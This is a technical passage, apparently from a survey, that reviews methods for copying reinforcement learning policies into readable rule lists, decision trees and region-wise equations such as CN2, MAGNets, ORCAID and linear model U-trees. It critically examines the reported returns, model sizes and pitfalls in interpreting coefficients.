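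If two actions have nearly equal probabilities, the critics are about evenly divided between them. This could be because the actions are equally good or because the critics' estimates are poor. Suppose the critics' estimates of the difference in value follow a bell curve with mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With two actions, both pass the 90% threshold only if $\Delta$ is less than about $0.07\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is about 1 point, $\Delta$ is then at most about 0.07 points, which is good evidence that the choice hardly matters. If $\sigma$ is 30 points, $\Delta$ may be as large as about 2 points. The critics also learn from the same stored experience, so they can all be wrong in the same way in a state that rarely came up.

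The threshold can also exclude good alternatives. If every critic correctly estimates that one action is worth −90 and another −90.1, the actor will almost always take the better one, and the other will not count as acceptable. This error may add rules to the list but does not harm the controller.

Coppens and colleagues suggest one could apply the same threshold to a DQN's action values, either directly or after a softmax. Applying it directly fails when the values are negative. In Mountain Car, if two actions have values of −90 and −110, the threshold is 90% of −90, or −81, which neither action reaches. Applying it after a softmax works, but the tolerance depends on the temperature $T$. Two actions are both acceptable if their values differ by no more than $T\ln(1/0.9)$, or about $0.105\,T$. An engineer could choose $T$ to allow, say, a difference of half a point.

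### A gridworld with mud

The effect of the set-valued labels is easiest to see in an illustrative task from Coppens and colleagues. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a 20 by 20 grid until it reaches the top right corner. It loses 1 point for each step and 10 for entering one of a few muddy cells near the centre.

Apart from the mud, going up and going right are equally good in all 361 cells outside the top row and the right-hand column. To use ordinary CN2, the researchers had to pick one of the two at random as the label for each cell. The rule "if $x \le 18$, go right" would then match the labels in only about 52% of the cells it covers. CN2 divided the grid into several sectors, some for going up and some for going right. With sets of acceptable actions, the same rule is correct in almost every cell it covers, and the list shrank to two rules:

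1. If $x \le 18$, go right.
2. If $x = 19$, go up.

These rules ignore the mud, so an agent that starts to the left of it walks straight through. A refinement step replaced the first rule with six more specific ones:

```
1.1  if x <= 18 and y = 10 and 8 <= x <= 9: go up
1.2  if x <= 18 and x >= 10:                go right
1.3  if x <= 18 and x <= 8:                 go right
1.4  if x <= 18 and y = 11:                 go up
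1.5  if x <= 18 and y = 9:                  go down
1.6  if x <= 18:                            go right
```

The refined list is close to optimal, although Coppens and colleagues report that it restores optimal performance. An agent that starts at the left end of row 9 follows rule 1.3 as far as column 9, then rule 1.5 sends it down a row to get round the mud. It reaches the goal in 31 steps, but would need only 29 if it went up first. The rules are also longer than necessary because each keeps the condition $x \le 18$ from the rule it replaces, even where another condition makes it redundant.

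### Ten rules for Mario

The main experiment used one altered level of the Mario AI benchmark, in which Mario should collect red coins and avoid green and blue ones. The network received the contents of the 10 by 10 grid of squares around Mario. Each square has 24 possible contents, with a separate binary input for each, which gives 2,400 inputs in total. The six actions are pressing one of five buttons or pressing none.

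Coppens and colleagues recorded 50 episodes and translated the binary inputs back into named contents such as "brick" or "red coin". They tried several settings and printed the rules from the most readable one, which used only the squares in front of Mario and excluded conditions with "is not". Each rule could have at most five conditions and had to cover at least 20 states. The beam search kept the ten best conditions in each round. The result was a list of ten rules, including these three:

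```
 2.  if (1, 5) is brick and (1, 0) is a red coin: go right
 6.  if (3, 5) is brick:                          jump
10.  otherwise:                                   jump
```

The numbers in brackets are the coordinates of a square relative to Mario. Seven of the ten rules output "jump", three output "go right", and the other four actions never appear. Rule 9 and the default both output "jump", so deleting rule 9 would change nothing.

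These rules did not earn high returns when they controlled Mario. Coppens and colleagues explain that jumping is most often the best action, so rules that maximise accuracy make Mario jump too often, but he also has to move right to finish the level.

The tolerance for similar actions may have contributed. Suppose the agent gets 100 points for reaching a flag, and the discount factor is 0.99. If Mario jumps on the spot once and the network then continues as usual, he reaches the flag one step later and the expected return falls by 1%. In every state, jumping therefore seems almost as good as going right. But the 1% loss accounts for only one jump. A network that mixes the two actions will still reach the flag, while a rule list that jumps at every step never will.

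### Refining the rules

To repair the list, Coppens and colleagues let the network play again and compared its action at each step with the action of the matching rule. Where the two differed, they added the state and the network's action to a new training set for that rule. They also added states that the rule had classified correctly, to keep the set balanced. CN2 then searched for new rules in each training set, starting from the old rule.

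The original rules remain as headings, with their refinements below them, so a reader can start with the general pattern and then look up exceptions. For example, rule 4 in the original list has two conditions and outputs "jump", while one of its refinements has seven conditions and outputs "go right". Three of the seven concern a single square, which must not contain a red coin, a blue coin or a border.

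Coppens and colleagues add every disagreement to the training data, whether or not it affects the return, although they describe the refinement as driven by performance. Unlike DAgger, their procedure leaves the network in control throughout.

Over 50 test episodes each, the refined rules and the network earned similar returns, and their box plots largely overlap. This is the only performance result for Mario, and it comes from one level and one trained network. The paper includes only one refined rule and does not give the length of the refined list, which is longer than the easily readable list that played badly.

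### Rules as a summary

Rules can also be used only to describe a policy, without controlling the agent. In *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*, McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022) used rules this way to summarise the policy of a DQN in a 5 by 5 gridworld. The agent must reach a goal square and avoid lava, which ends the episode. The DQN reached the goal in 97% of test episodes, with an average return of 1.83 out of a possible 1.9.

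The network took an image of the whole grid as input. The rules instead used the contents of six squares in front of the agent, which McCarthy and colleagues read directly from the simulator. They recorded 1,500 episodes from three trained agents and used an algorithm that searches for short rules made of "and" conditions joined by "or". Because the algorithm can distinguish only two classes, they used it first to separate moving forward from turning, then to separate left turns from right turns. The table shows how often the agent's action matched each rule when the rule's condition held.

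| Rule | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Turn if lava is ahead | 99% |
| Turn if a wall is ahead | 58% |
| When turning, go right if the goal is on the right | 100% |
| When turning, go right if a wall is on the left | 88% |
| When turning, go right if lava is ahead and ahead to the right | 85% |
| When turning, go right if lava is ahead, and the squares on the left and ahead to the right are empty | 69% |

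The low figure for walls is useful for finding faults. The agents moved forward in 42% of the states with a wall ahead, although driving into a wall wastes a step. McCarthy and colleagues mention that an agent occasionally got stuck until the episode ran out. An agent stuck in front of a wall would add many such states to the data, which may explain part of the figure.

The rules predicted with 80% accuracy whether the agent would turn, but this figure overstates how well they did. The F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, was only 62%. If that score refers to turns, the two figures imply that the agent turned in 16% to 36% of states. Always predicting "forward" would then have been right 64% to 84% of the time. For left and right turns, the accuracy was 84% and the F1 score 83%.

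Some errors were unavoidable because the rules used less information than the network. If the goal is behind the agent, the network has that information and can turn the agent round, but the rules use only the six squares ahead, which don't show the reason for the turn.

### More rules, better control

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, measured how performance changes with list length on three standard tasks by varying how finely the rules could divide each state variable. Two intervals per variable give a single threshold at the median, while twelve give eleven thresholds. An algorithm similar to CN2 then learned an ordered list from data collected with DAgger.

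The table compares the coarsest and finest lists with the network. The returns are averages over the middle half of 15 trained networks (five for the lunar lander), and the rule counts are approximate.

| Task | Network | Two intervals | Twelve intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 489.8 | 210 (9 rules) | 479.6 (120 rules) |
| Acrobot | −84.3 | −87.2 (12 rules) | −84.7 (85 rules) |
| Lunar lander | 221 | −201 (20 rules) | 155 (300 rules) |

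In Acrobot, a motor at the joint between two hanging links has to swing the lower one up to a target height. Here, a short list gives up very little. One list begins with two rules that explain most of the strategy:

1. If the outer link's velocity is at least 0.148 and the inner link's is below −0.022, apply positive torque.
2. If the inner link's velocity is at least −0.022 and the outer link's is below 0.148, apply negative torque.

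The motor pushes the inner and outer links in opposite directions. When the links are turning in opposite directions, these rules make the motor push each link in the direction it is already moving, much like the Mountain Car rule "push in the direction of travel".

Errors matter more in cart-pole. The nine-rule list pushes the cart towards the side on which the pole is leaning and agrees with the network in about 90% of states, but it rarely keeps the pole up for long enough because its small errors accumulate. A list of about 34 rules, with three intervals per variable, averaged a return of 473.3, just short of the 475 needed to solve the task. With four intervals, the return fell again because the thresholds were poorly placed. For the lander, even 300 rules left a large gap.

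Averaged over all resolutions, Garrido-Merchán's lists scored 76 to 79 points lower than two kinds of decision tree on cart-pole and 14 to 15 points lower on Acrobot. The paper describes the Acrobot result as a match, although the trees scored higher for all 15 networks.

Garrido-Merchán concludes that ordered lists are inherently worse at such tasks because they cannot share conditions between rules as a tree can. This can't be the whole explanation, since by Rivest's theorem a list can express any decision tree if its rules may have as many conditions as the tree has levels. Garrido-Merchán's algorithm allowed at most three conditions per rule and never revised its earlier choices of rules. The trees were also larger than the lists. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap. Better thresholds did not close the gap on average.

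The lists beat a version of the method of Coppens and colleagues by 59 points on cart-pole and 63 on Acrobot. But that version used an unordered set of rules that vote on the action, whereas their rules for Mario form an ordered list, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original method.

Garrido-Merchán also tried editing lists to increase their return, in a gridworld with a key, a locked door and 16,944 reachable states, which is small enough to calculate a policy's return exactly. The program tried adding, deleting and reordering rules, and kept a change only if the return increased. The 15 lists copied from networks that had not finished training started with an average return of 0.60, and 14 of them reached the optimum of 0.81 after at most two changes each. The changes also made the lists slightly less accurate as descriptions of the networks, with disagreement rising from about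 29% to 32% of the states the network visits.

### Pruning large trees

Another way to get a small set of rules is to fit a large tree and cut it down. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) compares three methods. The first limits the depth of the tree, and the second removes splits in regions where nearly all states have the same action. The third counts how often the controller visits each node and removes the least visited nodes in batches.

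A rarely visited node may still be essential, so the third method runs the pruned tree after removing each batch of nodes. If the return has dropped too far, the method restores the batch and tries again with half as many nodes. The designer sets how much return a single step may lose and how low the total return may fall. After every cut, all three methods merge neighbouring leaves with the same action, which does not change the policy.

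Before pruning, the copies earned nearly the same returns as the original networks on the simplest discrete tasks: 488 against 500 on cart-pole, −86 against −84 on Acrobot and −102 against −101 on Mountain Car. On cart-pole, the third method then pruned the tree to eight leaves and later to six without losing performance. On Acrobot, pruned trees sometimes earned higher returns than the unpruned tree, perhaps because pruning removed branches that had overfitted.

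The most detailed results are for a lunar lander with continuous engine thrust, where the network's return was 262.

| Leaves | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves kept 87% of the large tree's return with 3% of its leaves. It also did much better than the 116-leaf tree it was pruned from, with a return 68 points higher. That difference could easily be chance if each tree was tested on ten episodes, but chance would be an unlikely explanation with a hundred. The method also keeps a cut only if the measured return is high enough, which makes it more likely to keep trees whose test returns were high by chance.

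Ringer and Tokic found that the third method did best in most tasks, and that returns usually declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. Knowing where returns drop is more useful to a designer than a single pair of size and return, because it shows how small the rules can get before control breaks down. Another way to find the drop is to fit separate trees of different sizes, as *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) does with trees of 4 to 128 nodes. Shahnazari and colleagues, who learn rules from reward, let the designer set the maximum number of rules in advance.

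### What the inputs contribute

In all these experiments, the rules' inputs already had a clear meaning. Another of Garrido-Merchán's tests, DoorKey, shows how much that matters. An agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Garrido-Merchán trained networks on an 8 by 8 grid, copied them into rules and trees, and ran the copies on grids of other sizes.

One group of copies used inputs such as "the agent is facing the key" and "the next step on the shortest path to the door". The other used the coordinates of the agent and the objects.

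| Copy | Median size | 6 by 6 | 8 by 8 | 16 by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list, relational inputs | 9 rules | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| Ordinary tree, relational inputs | 17 leaves | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| Ordinary tree, coordinates | 359 leaves | 0 | 0.612 | 0 |

The rule list and the tree with the same inputs did about equally well on every grid, so the inputs made the difference, not the form of the rules. The list agreed with the network in 91% of states, compared with 99% for that tree.

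Much of the computation also happens in the code that produces the rules' inputs. The rule "if there is a path to the goal, follow it" is short because a search algorithm finds the path. In the similar gridworld with 16,944 states, one list has eight rules, but the path search and the code that computes the other conditions take up 133 lines, so checking the whole controller requires checking that code as well as the rules.

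A real robot would need a vision system, probably another neural network, to recognise lava, and the rules would be applied to that system's output, including its mistakes. McCarthy and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the squares from the simulator, which reports them without error, and Coppens and colleagues could translate Mario's inputs back into names exactly. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) moves on to Atari games, including Ms. Pac-Man, and reports that a decision tree outperformed the PPO network it was meant to explain. But a game screen shows the same few objects in the same colours every time, so they are far easier to identify than a pedestrian in the rain.

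## Experiments with rules that output equations

Approximating a smooth policy can take many rules if each one outputs a constant. If a rule instead outputs an equation, such as "force = 0.8 × position + 0.4", the output can vary within the region that the rule covers, so the list needs fewer rules. The reader then has to interpret coefficients as well as conditions, and the meaning of a coefficient depends on whether the equation predicts a logit, a control output or an action value.

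### MAGNets: one equation per action

Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *MAGNets*, begin by changing the network they want to copy. They insert a narrow layer of one to nine neurons between the last hidden layer and the output of a PPO policy network. Everything the network uses to choose an action has to pass through this layer, so if it has five neurons, five numbers determine the logits of all the actions. The method then works as follows:

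1. Train the network with PPO as usual.
2. Collect states from training and from the finished policy, and record the output of each narrow-layer neuron in each state.
3. For each of these neurons, train a separate ReLU network of 4 to 16 neurons that predicts the neuron's output from the state.
4. Copy the original network's last layer of weights, which turns the narrow layer's outputs into logits.

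The copied weights form one linear equation per action. In Mountain Car the narrow layer had five neurons, one of which always output zero, so four small networks $M_2$ to $M_5$ remain:

$$\begin{aligned}
r_{\text{left}} &= -1.261M_2 - 1.258M_3 + 1.243M_4 - 1.206M_5 + 0.524\\
r_{\text{none}} &= -0.650M_2 - 0.575M_3 - 0.525M_4 + 0.283M_5 + 0.060\\
r_{\text{right}} &= 1.290M_2 + 1.010M_3 - 0.925M_4 + 0.923M_5 - 0.654
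\end{aligned}$$

The controller computes all three logits and takes the action with the largest logit (*argmax*). If $M_4$ is 1 and the others are 0, the logits are 1.767, −0.465 and −1.579, so the controller pushes the car left.

Since only differences between logits matter, it is easier to read the equations after subtracting one from another:

$$r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{left}} = 2.551M_2 + 2.268M_3 - 2.168M_4 + 2.129M_5 - 1.178.$$

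The four coefficients are of similar size, so right ranks above left roughly when $M_2 + M_3 + M_5$ exceeds $M_4$ by more than half a unit. This description is short, but an engineer can't use it to work out at which positions and velocities the car pushes right without knowing what the four networks compute.

### Is this a rule list?

Dey and colleagues call the set of equations a "Rule List", but it resembles one only in having one equation per action. The equations are the last layer of a neural network, and networks also compute their variables. No equation has a condition that limits it to a region, and no single equation determines the action.

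One could obtain real rules by writing out the linear pieces of the small networks. Mountain Car uses four networks of 16 neurons each. If each network has a single layer, their 64 neurons can divide the state space into as many as 2,081 pieces, the same maximum as one layer of 64 neurons. Dey and colleagues point out that the policy can be expanded into a conventional program, but that program could be very long.

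Acrobot is a more favourable case because the narrow layer has only one neuron, which makes each logit a linear function of a single number $M$. As $M$ rises, which of the three logits is highest can change at most twice, so the policy is equivalent to a list of at most three rules with thresholds on $M$. However, $M$ is the output of a network with 16 neurons and six inputs, and the rules are no easier to interpret than that network.

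### How well the equations control

Dey and colleagues tested the method on 16 simulated tasks, with four random seeds and 100 episodes per test. The copies had about a tenth of the original networks' parameters on average, ranging from 0.6% for continuous Mountain Car to 44% for Humanoid, a simulated body with 376 state variables. The table shows average returns for half the tasks. The last column gives returns for a single small network trained with DAgger and the same size as one of the networks in the group.

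| Task | Original network | MAGNets | Single small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 97 |
| Mountain Car | −100 | −99 | −200 |
| Continuous Mountain Car | 93.3 | 89.2 | 0 |
| Acrobot | −61.6 | −76.8 | −70 |
| Lunar lander | 280 | 260 | 247 |
| Hopper | 1,285 | 1,303 | 837 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,807 | 4,570 | −92 |
| Walker2D | 2,091 | 1,898 | 477 |

Most copies came within 10% of the network's return. The exception was Acrobot, where increasing the network from two layers of eight neurons to two layers of ten raised the return from −76.8 to −70.3.

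The comparison with the single small network is weak evidence about whether splitting a policy into several networks helps, because the whole group is usually several times larger. In two of these tasks, Acrobot and continuous Mountain Car, the group has only one member, so the sizes are equal. The DAgger network did better in Acrobot and failed completely in continuous Mountain Car.

The copy's return depended heavily on the width of the narrow layer. On Hopper, the copy had an average return of 199 with two neurons, 274 with three and 1,274 with four. HalfCheetah has six motors, yet two neurons were enough for a return of 4,420, compared with 825 for one neuron and 4,615 for four. Dey and colleagues list the same return for the original network at every width, so it is unclear whether a very narrow layer would also harm the original network or only the copy. The original Hopper network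 was also a weak controller. Orfanos and Lelis's policies with six hidden neurons had almost three times its return on their version of the task.

A simpler design omits the small networks and writes each action's logit as a linear equation in the state variables. *ReShap* includes this design, *logistic regression*, among its baselines. On a lunar lander task, logistic regression kept 99.1% of a PPO network's return, while a decision tree kept 81.8%. The MAGNets copy kept 93% of the return of a different PPO network on the same task. These results are therefore poor evidence that the equations need networks as inputs.

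Each action needs its own equation, though. *ReShap* also tried a single linear equation that predicts the action's number, and this copy scored −258% of the PPO network's return. The lander's actions are numbered 0 for no engine, 1 for the left engine, 2 for the main engine and 3 for the right engine. If the network fires the left and right engines equally often in similar states, the best single prediction is 2, the main engine, which the network never uses there.

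### How ORCAID builds its regions

ORCAID produces rules in the ordinary sense, where each equation applies to its own region. The equations give control outputs such as forces, so a reader can compare them directly with what the motor does.

Recorded episodes contain many nearly identical states, for instance near the starting position, and a formula fitted to all the recorded states would mostly fit these similar ones. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues therefore scale every continuous state variable to between 0 and 1 and group the states into clusters. They then create new states by choosing cluster centres uniformly at random and adding noise. For Mountain Car, they reduced 1,000 recorded steps to 4 clusters and drew 1,000 new states with a noise level of 0.15. For HalfCheetah, they used 6,000 clusters and a noise level of 0.01.

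The algorithm then looks for an oblique boundary that divides the states into two groups, $L$ and $R$. For each candidate boundary, it fits a separate linear formula to the network's actions on each side and computes the weighted error

$$\ell = \frac{|L|}{N}\,\mathrm{MSE}_L + \frac{|R|}{N}\,\mathrm{MSE}_R,$$

where $|L|$ and $|R|$ are the numbers of states on the two sides, $N$ is the total and MSE is the mean squared error.

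With two state variables, a candidate boundary is a line through two randomly chosen states. With more variables, ORCAID first compresses the states to fewer dimensions and passes a flat boundary through as many states as there are remaining dimensions. It tries many candidates and keeps the best. If the error is still too large, an evolutionary search adjusts the boundary. The algorithm repeats this on each side of the boundary until the formulas fit well enough, too few states remain or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

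In each final region, ORCAID drops variables from the formula if their coefficients are close to zero or if the error hardly rises without them. It then tries to merge neighbouring regions by fitting one formula to both. It accepts the merge if the error is below a fixed limit, or if the error in each part rises by no more than 5%.

A merged region's description can be redundant, such as "($c_0$ and $c_1$) or ($c_0$ and not $c_1$)", which a standard method from circuit design shortens to "$c_0$". Finally, DAgger rounds add states where the rules and the network disagree strongly.

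### A two-rule policy for Mountain Car

The result for continuous Mountain Car has two rules:

1. If $c_0$, $c_2$ or $c_3$ holds, the force is $0.8x + 0.4$.
2. Otherwise, the force is $0.6x - 0.5v - 0.9$.

Here $c_0$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are linear conditions on position and velocity, and $x$ and $v$ are the scaled position and velocity. Suppose the car is at −0.3 and moving right at 0.035. If the scale covers the full permitted ranges, then

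$$x = \frac{-0.3 + 1.2}{1.8} = 0.5, \qquad v = \frac{0.035 + 0.07}{0.14} = 0.75.$$

If one of the three conditions holds, the force is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.8$, a strong push to the right. Otherwise it is $0.3 - 0.375 - 0.9 = -0.975$, an almost maximal push to the left.

Since $x$ and $v$ lie between 0 and 1, rule 1 always outputs at least 0.4 and rule 2 never outputs more than −0.3. The conditions alone therefore determine the direction, and the equations only adjust the strength. An engineer who wants to understand the strategy should start with the conditions, even though the equations are easier to read.

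### ORCAID against three other methods

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with three established methods on nine tasks. CART builds trees with single-variable thresholds and constant outputs. Cubist, based on Ross Quinlan's work, also uses single-variable thresholds but gives each rule a linear formula. RuleFit implements Friedman and Popescu's rule ensembles and adds a linear term for each state variable to the total. All three baselines also used DAgger rounds.

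For each task, the researchers trained three networks, made three copies of each network with every method, and tested each copy for 1,000 episodes. The table shows the copies' average return as a percentage of the network's, with model size in brackets. Size is the number of coefficients in the conditions and formulas plus the number of conditions needed to describe the regions.

| Task | ORCAID | CART | Cubist | RuleFit |
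|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98 (24) | 99 (185) | 97 (49) | 82 (61) |
| Pendulum | 92 (59) | 93 (1,625) | 95 (250) | 60 (43) |
| Lunar lander | 90 (316) | 39 (4,099) | 88 (1,161) | 79 (137) |
| Inverted pendulum | 84 (19) | 85 (848) | 82 (27) | 78 (61) |
| Inverted double pendulum | 103 (146) | 5 (4,147) | 69 (1,595) | 7 (94) |
| Reacher | 80 (457) | 56 (3,328) | 81 (4,820) | 42 (212) |
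| Swimmer | 90 (62) | 95 (2,384) | 101 (2,761) | 87 (109) |
| Hopper | 89 (720) | 17 (4,238) | 86 (850) | 85 (287) |
| HalfCheetah | 78 (3,215) | 47 (6,032) | 85 (7,500) | 46 (721) |

(Returns in Pendulum and Reacher are negative. The percentages for these tasks make sense only as the network's return divided by the copy's, so that lower still means worse.)

ORCAID's advantage is mainly in size. Cubist earned similar returns in most tasks, but its models were up to 45 times as large. The size measure favours models with few regions because it counts a condition once for every region that uses it. CART's Mountain Car tree has roughly 27 leaves, so stored as a tree it would need only 26 thresholds and 27 outputs, which is still about twice ORCAID's 24.

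HalfCheetah shows the limits of both methods. ORCAID's model contains 3,215 numbers, about a fortieth of the original network's roughly 129,000 weights and constants, but still too many for anyone to check against physics. Cubist earned a slightly higher return. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues consider the difference insignificant, but their figures make this hard to judge. The 95% intervals around ORCAID's 78% and Cubist's 85% barely touch, but the detailed results give 84% for what appears to be the same ORCAID model, which would leave almost no difference.

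### Low error and good control

Cubist had a lower error than ORCAID on the test states in seven of the nine tasks but a higher return in only four. In the inverted double pendulum task, where the policy must balance two linked poles on a cart, both methods had a mean squared error of 0.012, but ORCAID matched the network's return while Cubist reached only 69% of it. Even a small error in force can topple the poles if it comes at a critical moment.

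The detailed results for the single inverted pendulum are more surprising. With one rule, Cubist is a linear formula with four numbers, and it achieved 101% of the network's return. Adding a second rule reduced its test error from 0.017 to 0.012, but its return fell to 63%. Engineers have long used linear formulas to balance poles that are close to upright, so one formula is plausibly enough. The model in the table has four rules and a return of 82%, because the researchers also used test error to decide when to stop adding rules. For this task they would have done better to start with the simplest controller and test it in the simulator.

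Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also removed parts of ORCAID one at a time. Replacing the formulas with constants reduced the return in Pendulum from 92% to 78% at the same depth, and in Swimmer from 90% to 83%. Leaving out DAgger made no difference to the return at that depth in Pendulum but lowered it by 18 points in Swimmer. Leaving out merging and simplification hardly changed the return but made the models 17% to 26% larger.

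*Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees* (2025) allows nonlinear formulas in the leaves of its decision trees. The trees copy a controller that plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at each step, rather than a policy learned by reinforcement learning. They controlled the system better than trees with constant or linear leaves. However, the effect of a coefficient in a nonlinear formula varies with the state, so the coefficient is harder to interpret by itself.

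### Linear model U-trees

Linear model U-trees predict action values, so their coefficients are in points of return. The method in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* copies a DQN by growing a separate tree for each action. Each leaf has a linear formula

$$Q(s) = w_0 + \sum_j w_j s_j,$$

and the controller takes the action whose tree predicts the highest value.

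The training states can come from the DQN's own training or from new episodes, in which the agent acts at random at first and then follows the finished DQN more and more often. The trees grow as data arrive. The algorithm sends each batch of states to the matching leaves and adjusts their formulas by gradient descent. If a leaf's formula still fits poorly, it splits the leaf at the threshold that leaves the least variance in the action values on each side.

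ORCAID chooses boundaries by how well formulas fit on each side, which can give very different regions from the U-tree's variance-based splits. Suppose the action value is $|s - 0.5|$ for states spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes a V shape. Two linear formulas reproduce it exactly if the boundary is at 0.5. But each half has the same mean and variance as the whole, so splitting there doesn't reduce the variance. The U-tree will split elsewhere and need more leaves.

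The original experiments used Mountain Car, cart-pole and the game Flappy Bird. Among the copying methods, U-trees earned returns closest to the DQN's. M5, an older algorithm that fitted model trees to a complete dataset, had lower errors in Mountain Car and Flappy Bird.

In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning* (2024), Green and Sheppard studied two ways of pruning the trees. One stops splitting a leaf once its error is below a threshold. The other removes branches from the finished tree if their common ancestor predicts new data better than they do. For each task, they trained a DQN to a target return, saved it, and saved it again after at least 1,000 more episodes. They considered the saved network that tolerated more random noise in its action values to be the more robust one.

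The table gives the range over all four combinations of pruning. Returns are medians.

| Task and network | Median error of trees | Network's return | Trees' return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, less robust | 131 to 158 | −146.5 | −200 |
| Mountain Car, more robust | 462 to 497 | −141.3 | −155.5 to −152.8 |
| Cart-pole, less robust | 1.1 to 3.3 | 500 | 15 to 19 |
| Cart-pole, more robust | 1.3 to 1.6 | 500 | 54 to 75 |
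| Acrobot, less robust | 25 to 26 | −78 | −397 to −306 |
| Acrobot, more robust | 21 to 22 | −75 | −352 to −247 |

In Mountain Car, the trees with errors about three times as large controlled the car much better than the trees with smaller errors, which did not reach the flag in a typical episode. In cart-pole, all the trees scored far below the network, and some did worse than a random agent, which scored 21.

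Pruning the trees afterwards made them smaller and often reduced the error, but did not reliably improve control. For the less robust cart-pole network, pruning cut the number of leaves from 121 to 64 and the median error from 3.3 to 1.2, but the return stayed below 20.

In Mountain Car, with a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, every true action value lies between −100 and 0. A median error above 100 is possible only if the network, the trees or both often predict impossible returns. The more robust network also kept its return with random errors of up to about 109 points in each action value, so its values for different actions were probably much further apart than real returns could be. An engineer therefore can't assume that a coefficient in these trees measures real points of return, even if the tree copies the network well. The errors for the two networks may also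 be on different scales.

On cart-pole, as in the Atari games that Rusu and colleagues used, the values of different actions are probably very close, because the controller can usually correct one wrong push. An error of 1 point in each tree can then easily reverse the order of the actions. Green and Sheppard add that the trees may drive the system into states for which the network never learned a good policy.

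### Reading a coefficient

The size of a coefficient depends on the units of its variable. In rule 2 of the Mountain Car policy, the coefficients of position and velocity are 0.6 and −0.5, which look about equally important. Converting the scaled variables back to the simulator's units gives

$$\text{force} = 0.33\,(\text{position}) - 3.57\,(\text{velocity}) - 0.75.$$

The velocity now seems ten times as important, although the controller is the same. A better measure of importance is the coefficient multiplied by how much the variable varies within the region. If the velocity varies by only 0.014 there, it changes the force by 0.05.

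A coefficient may also have no effect. When the scaled position is above 0.75 (0.15 on the track), Rule 1 outputs more than 1, and the simulator clips the force to 1. Moving further right then no longer changes the force.

Correlated variables are harder to deal with. Suppose two sensors measure the same distance and always agree in the data. The formulas $2s_1$, $s_1 + s_2$ and $5s_1 - 3s_2$ then fit equally well. The data contain no evidence that a higher reading from the second sensor reduces the output, although the last formula appears to show this. If one of the sensors later fails, the three formulas will give very different outputs. When an algorithm such as ORCAID removes superfluous variables, it might keep either sensor, and the absence of the other does not mean that the network ignores it.

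Some variables cannot change separately even in principle. The state in the Pendulum task, for example, includes the cosine and sine of the pendulum's angle. A coefficient for the cosine seems to describe the effect of raising the cosine while the sine stays the same, which no small turn of the pendulum can do. To find the effect of a small turn, one has to change both and add their contributions.

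When the equations output logits or action values, only the difference between two actions' coefficients affects the choice between them. In U-trees, this comparison is valid only while the state stays in the same leaf of each action's tree, and the two trees' leaves usually have different boundaries.

Even the developers of a method can misread a formula. One ORCAID model divides the states of Swimmer, a simulated chain of links that propels itself through a fluid, into two regions. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say that both torques are negative in one of them, as the formulas show. In that region, the formula for the first torque is

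$$0.3a - 0.8b + c - 0.6d + 0.4,$$

where $a$ is the angle of the body, $b$ and $c$ are the angles of the two joints, and $d$ is a velocity. A state with every variable at 0.5, the middle of its scaled range, belongs to this region, and its first torque is $0.15 - 0.4 + 0.5 - 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.35$. The second torque is 0. The description may be accurate for the states that a swimming motion typically produces, but it does not follow from the formulas.

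### Jumps at the borders

A ReLU network is continuous, so its exact linear pieces always meet at their borders. ORCAID fits the formula for each region separately, and nothing makes neighbouring formulas agree where the regions meet. Two linear formulas $f_1$ and $f_2$ agree along the whole border $w \cdot s = b$ only if

$$f_1(s) - f_2(s) = k\,(w \cdot s - b)$$

for some constant $k$. In the Mountain Car policy, the formula for rule 1 minus the formula for rule 2 is $0.2x + 0.5v + 1.3$. This is at least 1.3 in every state, so the force jumps by at least 1.3 wherever the car crosses from one region to the other.

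That jump does no harm, since a good Mountain Car policy switches abruptly between pushing left and pushing right anyway. In Pendulum, where the controller has to swing a pendulum up and hold it there, a jump can be more troublesome. One ORCAID model for this task has four regions, and two of its formulas are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{region 0:}\quad & -4.94x - 4.66y + 6.07\\
\text{region 1:}\quad & -1.11x - 1.04y - 1.41\omega + 3.47.
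\end{aligned}$$

Here $x$, $y$ and $\omega$ are the scaled cosine, sine and angular velocity. The border between the regions is $0.19x + 0.41y + 0.89\omega = 0.87$. If each variable's full range is scaled to $[0, 1]$, an upright pendulum has $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$, and it reaches the border at $\omega = 0.534$, or about 0.54 radians per second. As the speed rises past this value, the torque switches from 1.09 in the direction of motion to 1.20 in the opposite direction, a change of more than half the motor's range of −2 to 2.

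Near such a border, a controller can repeatedly push the system across at one step and back at the next, which engineers call *chattering*. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes it in a decision tree with constant outputs that copied a continuous neural-network controller. On recorded states, the tree's forces followed the network's fairly closely. When the tree controlled the system itself, it switched rapidly between opposite forces, whereas the network's forces changed smoothly. On a real machine, this could wear out the motor or shake the structure. Chattering may not lower the return, because many reward functions penalise large forces but not sudden changes.

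A jump is sometimes a reasonable approximation, because the network's torque may change very steeply near that border, and a surrogate with few regions has to represent a steep slope as a jump. An engineer can check for a jump in the network itself by computing its outputs along a short line across the border. If they change gradually, the jump comes from the surrogate.

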